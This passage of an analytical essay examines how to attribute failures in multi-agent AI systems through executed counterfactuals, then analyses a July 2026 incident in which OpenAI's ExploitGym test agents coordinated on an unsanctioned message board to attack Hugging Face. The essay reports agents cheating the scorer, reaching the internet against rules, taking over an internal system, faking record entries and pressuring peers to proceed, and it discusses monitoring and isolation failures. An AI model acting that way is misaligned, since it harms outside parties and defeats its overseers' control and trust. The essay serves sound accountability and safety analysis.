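| the stock cut (week 2) | 64% | 36 points |
| the merged routes (week 3) | 80% | 20 points |

The fee rise seems to matter most, but only because re-running that decision also lets the other two agents act differently. Shah therefore selects the latest step that still has a statistically clear effect, which he calls the point of commitment. For North, with enough re-runs, this is the merging of the routes. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects the fee rise in the same case, so running the counterfactuals does not remove the need to choose among them.

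Shah's program can also divide the effect among several steps with Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every combination of the others. In this example, each agent gets about 16 of the 49 points. The method still works with the fourth change, where North would close in 82 per cent of re-runs even if all four agents decided afresh. Each agent then gets 4.5 of the remaining 18 points.

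An agent with a good local reason may make the same choice every time. If all three agents did, re-running their decisions would change nothing, and the program would report that no step mattered. The owner would have to force an agent to act differently to see that the closure depended on its action. Both results would be correct, because the closure would depend on what each agent did, but the agents would almost certainly have done the same thing again.

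| Work | Executes the counterfactual? | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | no | 53.5% of agents and 14.2% of steps correct |
| Xia and colleagues | no | 69% and 38% on short records, 62.5% and 17% on long ones |
| Ma and colleagues | yes | 18%, 28% and 49% of failures repaired |
| Shah | yes | correct answers on two artificial models with known causes |

These results are not comparable, because the first two rows measure agreement with human labels. Shah has not yet shown that his method finds the cause in a real organization's records. A later benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids uncertain labels by creating failures with a known cause. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), it replays the first part of a recorded run exactly, inserts one error and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326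 labelled failures. But a method that does well on failures with one inserted error may do worse on outcomes like North's, where no single action was an error.

### Whether the restored state is the same

Re-running an agent tests the counterfactual only if the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce propose a standard for testing claims that an agent acted as it did because of something in its history. The person making the claim should restore a state from the middle of the run, change only the part of the history that the explanation names, and let the same agent continue. They should also measure how well the restored system matches the original when nothing has been changed, and report the result, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a replay certificate.

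They group the useful alterations into four kinds:

- **Healed history:** repair the errors in the agent's record.
- **Provenance swap:** keep the words identical but attribute them to a different source. In one experiment they cite, agents corrected a wrong claim far more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory instead of from their own reasoning.
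- **Placebo history:** replace the record with harmless material of the same length, in case length alone was the problem.
- **Injection:** add an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

Editing an agent's history does not change the agent's actual situation. If the owner showed the logistics agent a record in which the fee had never risen, North would still have only 70 orders in week 3, which could not have followed from that record. The edit would measure the direct effect of what the agent read. To find the fee's total effect, the owner would have to re-run the agents from week 1 without the increase.

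Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether identical snapshots behave identically. They used a scripted procedure instead of a language model so that any difference had to come from the restoration. They took 24 states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random 5 or 20 per cent of the time. A digital fingerprint confirmed that each restored copy matched its snapshot.

| Comparison | Differences in 24 states, 5% failures | Differences in 24 states, 20% failures |
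|---|---|---|
| restored snapshot against the live run | 9 | 20 |
| five restored copies against one another | 0 | 0 |
| snapshot with the random stream restored, against the live run | 0 | 0 |

The saved state lacked the program's position in its stream of random numbers. A computer usually generates these numbers in a fixed order from a starting value. The live run had already used some of them, but each restored copy started from the beginning, so tools failed at different times. Saving and restoring the position removed every difference.

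The five copies agreed with one another because they all had the same wrong position. If an owner restored the forecasting agent five times and got five identical answers, those answers could still differ from what the agent would have done in week 2, though the agreement would probably reassure the owner. The restored copies have to be compared with the original run, continued without any change. Comparing only final results is not enough. The script retried failed calls until they worked, so its final grade was the same in all 24 states at both failure rates. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how much such differences would affect an agent run by a language model, which might react to a failed call by trying something else.

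A record of agents' actions can also mislead when it is read without re-running the agents. In a large set of agent safety tests, 85 per cent of the unsafe actions in attacked runs followed harmful content that had arrived through an online service rather than through local files or memory. This does not show that services are the more dangerous route, because 85 per cent of the labelled tests had used them to deliver the content. After adjustment, the data showed no clear difference between the routes.

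According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the existing methods that re-run agents reports a measured replay certificate. Shah's program is designed to compute one, but his paper gives no figure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own proposal is a short workshop paper, and neither of its measurements applies the full standard. But it makes a good case for asking anyone who presents an executed counterfactual how closely an unchanged re-run matched the original.

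### One run or many

"North would have stayed open" can be a claim about a single path, meaning that North would have stayed open in that same run, with the same chance events, if one thing had differed. Testing this requires exact replay. The statement can also be a claim about a distribution, meaning that North would have stayed open more often across many runs. Testing this requires repeated runs with and without the change, and evidence that the restored system behaves like the original on average.

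Exact replay of a language model is possible in principle. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and draws each from a set of probabilities P. One can write the draw as

next token = the token v with the largest value of log P(v) + U(v)

where U(v) is random noise. If the noise is on file, the owner can change the prompt, keep the noise and see what the model would have written with the same luck. In practice, most organizations rent their models from a provider. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of four comparisons gave the same answer. On a system they controlled, all 34 did. An owner who uses a hosted model will usually have to settle for distributional claims.

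*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) compares two ways of estimating what would have happened if an operator had given different instructions to an agent that configures a mobile phone network. One is to give the new instructions to the real system, which ignores the conditions at the time, such as how many people were using the network. The other, the paper's own method, infers those conditions from the original run and reuses them in a simulator, along with the agent's saved noise. Over 100 test cases, the paper's method had an average error of 0.15 for network speed and 0.35 for delay, compared with 0.28 and 0.52 for re-running the real system.

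So a simulator that accounts for the circumstances can do better than a re-run of the real system. But the "real" network in this experiment was a simulation, and the method's simulator was a simplified version of the same software. A model of North's customers would be much less accurate.

### Whether the words or the meaning should stay the same

Reusing the noise keeps the agent's words as close as possible to the original ones, but the words can be the wrong thing to preserve. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the agent had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal. Counterfactuals over tokens make "2" more likely because the agent chose "2" before, so they predict that a cautious agent would confront the lion.

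They solve this by describing the action by its meaning, here cautious or courageous, working out what the same tendency would lead to in the new scene, and then choosing among the actions that fit. In one test, they altered a language model so that its biographies of men became biographies of women. Counterfactuals over tokens changed the person's profession in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for counterfactuals over meaning. The comparison favours their method, which was designed to preserve the profession. The models were also small and old. The method does not need access to a model's internals, but it requires many samples.

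For principals, the level of meaning is usually the right one. An owner who asks what the pricing agent would have done if vans had been cheaper wants to know whether it would still have raised the fee to cover costs, not how it would have worded its message. But someone has to decide which meaning to hold fixed, because the same fee rise could come from an agent that covers its costs or from one that charges as much as customers will pay.

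### What the owner cannot reset

The owner can re-run the agents but not the customers, and some households in North may have found another grocer since week 1. Re-running the forecasting agent can show whether a higher waste limit would have prevented the stock cut, but the owner can only estimate how many orders this would have saved. The report on North should separate the test result from the estimate, because a precise result for the agent can make the whole counterfactual about the closure look better tested than it is.

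Agents also act on the world in ways that a re-run must not repeat, such as paying a supplier or writing to customers. Shah's demonstrations use stand-ins for the tools that take such actions, and he treats real tools with side effects as outside the method's scope. A stand-in can return the recorded reply if the agent repeats its original request, but someone has to invent the reply to a new request.

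The provider may also retire the model behind the forecasting agent. The owner can then run its successor on the same data, but this shows what a different agent would have done. The owner could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the model, which is possible with open models but rarely with rented ones. Otherwise, an owner who expects to need such tests could run them soon after an important outcome.

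Cost limits how much anyone can test. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built team took about 50 steps per task on average. Deciding each of 50 steps afresh 20 times means running 1,000 continuations. These start halfway through on average, so they take about as much computation as 500 full runs. Judges that only read the records are far cheaper. Xia and colleagues compared their judge with AgenTracer, which uses replays to train a model to find errors. On the longer records, their judge took 315 seconds and cost $0.15, including training, while AgenTracer took 6,752 seconds and cost $3.20. A sensible compromise is to let a judge suggest a few steps and then re-run only those, as Ma and colleagues do.

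Re-running agents is also harder in large organizations, because their agents work at the same time. Zhang et al. and Xia et al. assume that only one agent acts at each step, and Ma et al. leave out records of agents that work in parallel. If the pricing and forecasting agents both read North's figures on the same morning, the result may depend on which one finishes first. A restored system can reproduce that result only if the record includes the order of events.

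### Judging counterfactuals that no one can run

Historians and political scientists cannot re-run the events they study. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposes six criteria for judging counterfactuals. The claim that North would have stayed open if the fee had not risen shows how the criteria work.

| Criterion | What it requires | For North |
|---|---|---|
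| Clarity | state exactly what changes and what follows | the old fee stays from week 1, and North has at least 70 orders in week 3 |
| Logical consistency | the links between the two must be compatible with each other and with the change | if the old fee would have led another agent to cut delivery hours, the hours cannot stay the same |
| Historical consistency | alter as few established facts as possible | do not also assume a different waste limit |
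| Theoretical consistency | agree with well-established theory | people order less when delivery costs more |
| Statistical consistency | agree with well-established statistical patterns | a loss of 15 orders matches what earlier fee rises did |
| Projectability | imply something that one can check against new evidence | the next fee rise in a similar region should cost about as many orders |

The criteria can rule out a careless claim, but several claims will often pass. The counterfactuals about the fee, the stock and the routes could all do so. Projectability is probably the most useful criterion to an owner, because it turns a claim about the past into a prediction. If a reporting agent had invented the effect of the fee, its prediction could fail publicly the next time the fee rose.

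Similar units provide another kind of evidence, as South does for the effect of North's stock cut. The comparison assumes that, without the cut, orders in the two regions would have changed by the same amount. The owner can check whether their orders rose and fell together in the months before week 1, and whether other regions without a stock cut did about as well as South. If no single region closely resembles North, a weighted average of several may. Even a good comparison shows what happened in similar regions, which may not be exactly what would have happened in North without the cut.

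An AI-run organization could make such comparisons easier by having its agents introduce fee rises and route changes in a few randomly chosen regions first, and in the others some weeks later. The owner would then have a fair comparison for every change, though some of the savings would be delayed. Customers cannot be restored to an earlier state, so for them this is the nearest available substitute for a re-run.

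## A documented case: the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI set AI agents a cybersecurity test, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. No person had ordered the attack. OpenAI had to ask the same question about these agents that the retailer's owner asks in the imaginary case. The agents left extensive records, so we can examine what the attack depended on and how well that has been shown.

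The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July, intending to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control such systems, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to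 release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off for the test.

The agents were mostly looking for information about how OpenAI would score them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already got the right flag by cheating. But they expected a scorer to check whether they had used the specified weakness, and hoped to find out on Hugging Face how to pass that check dishonestly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

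### Whether anyone decided on the attack

If OpenAI's leaders ask "Why did our agents break into Hugging Face?", the outcome was not undecided, because hundreds of agents were trying to do exactly that and wrote down why. Wijk and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason in the agent's record | Agents out of 100 |
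|---|---|
| learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| find solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| reset the software that the agent had to break into | 25 |
| help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this sorting closely. Even if it is accurate, each reason explains only why one agent joined. The leaders might also ask why 700 agents attacked a company together, and it is much less clear that anyone decided that. On 9 July, the agent that had founded the message board asked whether anybody had access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. Another agent took up the search and reported a first success the next day. Early on 11 July, it reported a bigger one, and hundreds of agents left other projects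 to join. This resembles Schelling's row of houses, except that the agents could see the pattern forming and many of them liked it.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the busiest organizer was not a primary coordinator of the attack. This agent issued about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. It sent some orders related to the attack, but most of its assignments concerned ways to fool the scorer. Other agents became primary coordinators on 11 July, when the attack was already growing. They decided a lot about how it was carried out, such as which agents worked on which part, but that does not mean they decided that there should be an attack.

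The agents could also have decided as a group. They had conventions for claiming, approving and vetoing actions. When one agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to request access, it asked the others for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The answer to "Why did the agents not email the owner?" is therefore a decision-maker's reason. The investigators describe no comparable vote on whether to attack Hugging Face.

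### Whether managers' decisions explain it

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, published in November, think that looking for the agents' reasons is the wrong place to start. They argue that what a model does is "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". Agents can act for a long time without approval, but OpenAI's managers set their goals and limits. Nguyen and her co-authors, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar, classify the attack as a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. They rely on a sequence of events that they take mainly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

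- **26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI did not shut anything down.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 to 7 July:** After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system. It made some fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July.
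- **20 to 29 July:** OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved in the attack, but took until 29 July to find and shut down the last active copy.

Nguyen and colleagues list the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June, but Wijk and colleagues date them to 8–13 July. These figures therefore do not show what staff could have seen in June. The rest of the sequence largely matches OpenAI's technical report, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

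Resuming the tests on 7 July is the clearest but-for cause among the decisions people made, because the agents in the attack came from runs that OpenAI launched afterwards. But the managers who approved the restart may not have understood what they were approving. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling the outage did not know about the message board or see the significance of agents communicating with one another. If so, nobody decided to let a thousand agents collaborate; the leaders decided only to resume a test after repairing a fault.

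Curren's conditions for suspecting design were power, effort and foresight. OpenAI's managers had the power to stop the tests, and nobody has suggested that they were trying to get Hugging Face attacked. The dispute is about foresight. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a briefing for policymakers, mentions media reports that OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to such incidents. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. If the warnings reached the people who approved the restart, those people would be much more to blame, although they still would not have decided on the attack.

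Nguyen and her co-authors seem right that OpenAI can be answerable without anyone having chosen the outcome, much as a landlord can be answerable for a fire in an unsafe building. But managers' decisions don't explain why about 1,200 agents used the message board and the others didn't, since the same decisions applied to tens of thousands of agents. Explaining that difference, and preventing a repeat, also requires studying the agents.

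### What would have had to differ

Wijk and colleagues did not re-run any agents under changed conditions. They could not have re-run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI ran one relevant experiment, but most of the evidence comes from records of what happened.

| What would have differed | Evidence that it mattered | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
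| no impossible tasks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved | inferred |
| real isolation | the agents needed the internet to reach Hugging Face | inferred, but almost certain |
| no busiest organizer | it issued about 10% of assignments but did not lead the attack | inferred, and probably made little difference |
| a stop in June | agents were communicating again within a day of the restart in July | inferred, and depends on what followed the stop |
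| another belief about scoring | 97 of 100 agents cited the scorer when they joined | inferred |
| the safeguards OpenAI gives its customers | attacks on infrastructure became over 100 times rarer in new runs | tested, but only in preliminary experiments |
| OpenAI's current monitoring | it would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | checked against old records, not re-run |

**Impossible tasks.** No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of these are impossible. Based on OpenAI's percentages, unsolved tasks were about 47 times as likely as solved ones to come up on the board, so it is plausible that the attack would not have happened without the impossible tasks. But some unsolved tasks may only be very hard, and agents stuck on those might have behaved the same way. Agents that did more reasoning were also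 more likely to use the board, so a smaller reasoning allowance for each agent might have prevented the attack even with the impossible tasks left in.

**Isolation.** The attack would not have happened if the isolation had worked, but that is not very informative, because OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents. Isolation from the internet and isolation from one another would have had different effects. Without internet access, the agents could not have attacked an outside company. With internet access but no contact with one another, some might still have tried, since an agent had already searched Hugging Face in May for a file it needed. The damage would probably have been smaller, because Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone.

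**Coordinators.** Removing the busiest organizer would probably not have stopped the attack, for the reasons already given. Removing the agent that founded the main board might not have stopped it either, because agents in the same runs had set up another board about five hours earlier, and agents could have used that one instead. In that case, the founding of the main board would not be a but-for cause of the attack, even though it was part of how the attack happened, like Suzy's throw at the bottle. We don't know whether the earlier board would have attracted as many agents, since the main one soon became far more popular.

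By early on 12 July, the eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped running, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. We cannot tell from the drop what the coordinators contributed, because a large share of all the agents on the board stopped at about the same time, for reasons that the investigators could not establish.

The counterfactual "if OpenAI had stopped the run in June" fails Tetlock and Belkin's criterion of clarity unless it specifies what would have followed the stop. If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June, rebuilt the affected system and started again, the result might have been much the same. OpenAI did roughly this in early July, which erased the old message board, and agents found a new way to communicate within a day. If OpenAI had kept the tests off until it understood why agents were communicating,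 the July attack would almost certainly not have happened.

A stop in May might also have changed the agents' tendencies as well as their opportunities. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its infrastructure and serious cases of unauthorized communication increased over a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour.

**Beliefs about scoring.** An agent that knew the flag was enough could have submitted it and finished. That would probably have prevented much of the attack, but only because cheating would have worked, which OpenAI would not want. Agents could instead have believed they would get credit for reporting a broken task. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for doing so, or for stopping safely. Beliefs about scoring would be relatively easy to test, since a tester could change only the instructions about scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol would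 be available for such a test, but it powered only about one in twenty of the agents involved.

**Customer safeguards.** After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate "can fall" to less than one per cent of its original level when the model has the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This is the only counterfactual in the table that anyone has tested by running agents. But the experiment used new runs instead of restoring the July agents, so it measures how often such behaviour occurs, not what those agents would have done. OpenAI does not name the model, and it changed the instructions and the software together. "Can fall" may also describe the best case. OpenAI's report attributes the result to ChatGPT's setup in one place and to the setup of Codex, its coding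 tool, in another.

The result supports the view of Nguyen and her co-authors more than OpenAI's. They write that there is no evidence these agents could not be controlled, and here a choice people made about the test seems to have made a large difference. OpenAI had a reason to switch off the filters that block hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do, but it is less obvious that it also had to leave out the instructions to stay within bounds.

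OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team in time. At most, this shows that someone would have received an alert. That might have stopped the attack, but on 27 June staff received an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI also improved the monitoring after learning what happened in July, so it may do less well on a different kind of incident.

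### Agents that refused

The agents that did not join can serve as a foil. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents on the board from the period of the attack. Over 90 per cent took part, so no more than about 50 did not. Some of those may have been busy with other projects. At least one refused outright because it judged the activity malicious, and OpenAI quotes two that declined, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical".

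Recognizing that the attack was wrong cannot fully explain why these agents refused, because many agents that joined had also written that it was outside their task or ethically doubtful. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Messages from other agents may have been part of the difference. One agent hesitated over running code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

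The difference may also have been luck. Someone with access to the model could check this with Shah's method, by letting a refusing agent decide again many times. If it joined in 18 of 20 re-runs, we could learn little from its refusal about what set it apart from the agents that joined. If it refused in 18, it would be worth finding out what in its history led it to refuse.

A comparison with the agents that never used the board gives a different answer. Those agents less often had unsolved tasks, and they tended to do less reasoning. OpenAI controlled both conditions, whereas a comparison with the refusals draws attention to the agents' character. If a company could use only one foil in its report, its choice would determine whether the report focused on the agents' character or on conditions the company controlled.

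No agent alerted a person either. The investigators searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A reporting channel alone would probably have changed little, since so few agents considered reporting.

### Limits of the investigation

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They started with about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received about 1,200 records, some of which they already had, and substantially revised their account. If they had stopped after the first visit, an honest report could still have misled readers about how the agents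 worked together.

OpenAI also defined the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had responded. Nguyen and her co-authors consider these matters the most important, so the independent investigation cannot settle whether they are right. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

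The records are imperfect. They contain a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board, and about 7 per cent of the agents' records include entries that the agents had faked. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of faking, but they cannot rule out subtler ones. They also had to estimate the times of individual actions. The estimates were usually accurate to within a minute, but the worst one they found was about nine hours off. Timing errors like this could be a serious problem for anyone who tried to replay agents that were reacting to one another.

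There was too much material for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had joined the attack, did most of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They found no specific case of it lying, but they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also acknowledge that they considered how their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their judgments.

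### Who benefits from which counterfactual

Everyone involved can choose a counterfactual that is probably true and puts the main difference in what somebody else did. OpenAI has an interest in emphasising the impossible tasks, which the creators of ExploitGym wrote, and in presenting the attack as what its technical report calls a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". OpenAI also asked for the investigators' last question, on whether the nature of the test had contributed. That doesn't make the answer wrong, and the figure of 93 per cent is hard to dismiss. OpenAI has also published counterfactuals that count against it, including the one about its customer safeguards, though that one could also help it commercially because it suggests that the products people can buy are safer than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

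ExploitGym's creators would presumably prefer to talk about isolation, since OpenAI ran the test. Hugging Face presumably would too, because the attack would also have failed if its systems had had no weaknesses. That counterfactual resembles the landlord's advice to his tenants about fountain walls. Nguyen and colleagues write for regulators and prosecutors, who need someone to hold responsible, so they emphasize decisions managers could have made differently. METR and Redwood Research study how AI agents behave, and the terms of their investigation directed them to the agents. These interests don't show bad faith, but they are a reason to read the accounts together.

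By early November 2026, several public bodies were looking into the attack. Nguyen and colleagues list a subcommittee of the US Senate, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. They also report that outside researchers and other companies have disclosed at least a dozen further security incidents involving OpenAI. On their account, the inquiries had so far added little evidence about the attack's causes, and nearly everything known about it came from four sources: OpenAI's technical report, the METR and Redwood report, an account by Hugging Face, and a conference briefing by OpenAI's researchers.

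The inquiries could still add information that the agents' records cannot contain. An inquiry that can demand documents and testimony could establish why someone at OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, what that person knew about the message board, who else knew, and whether the tests would have resumed if the information had been passed on. The last question is a counterfactual about people, so no one can test it by rerunning the events.
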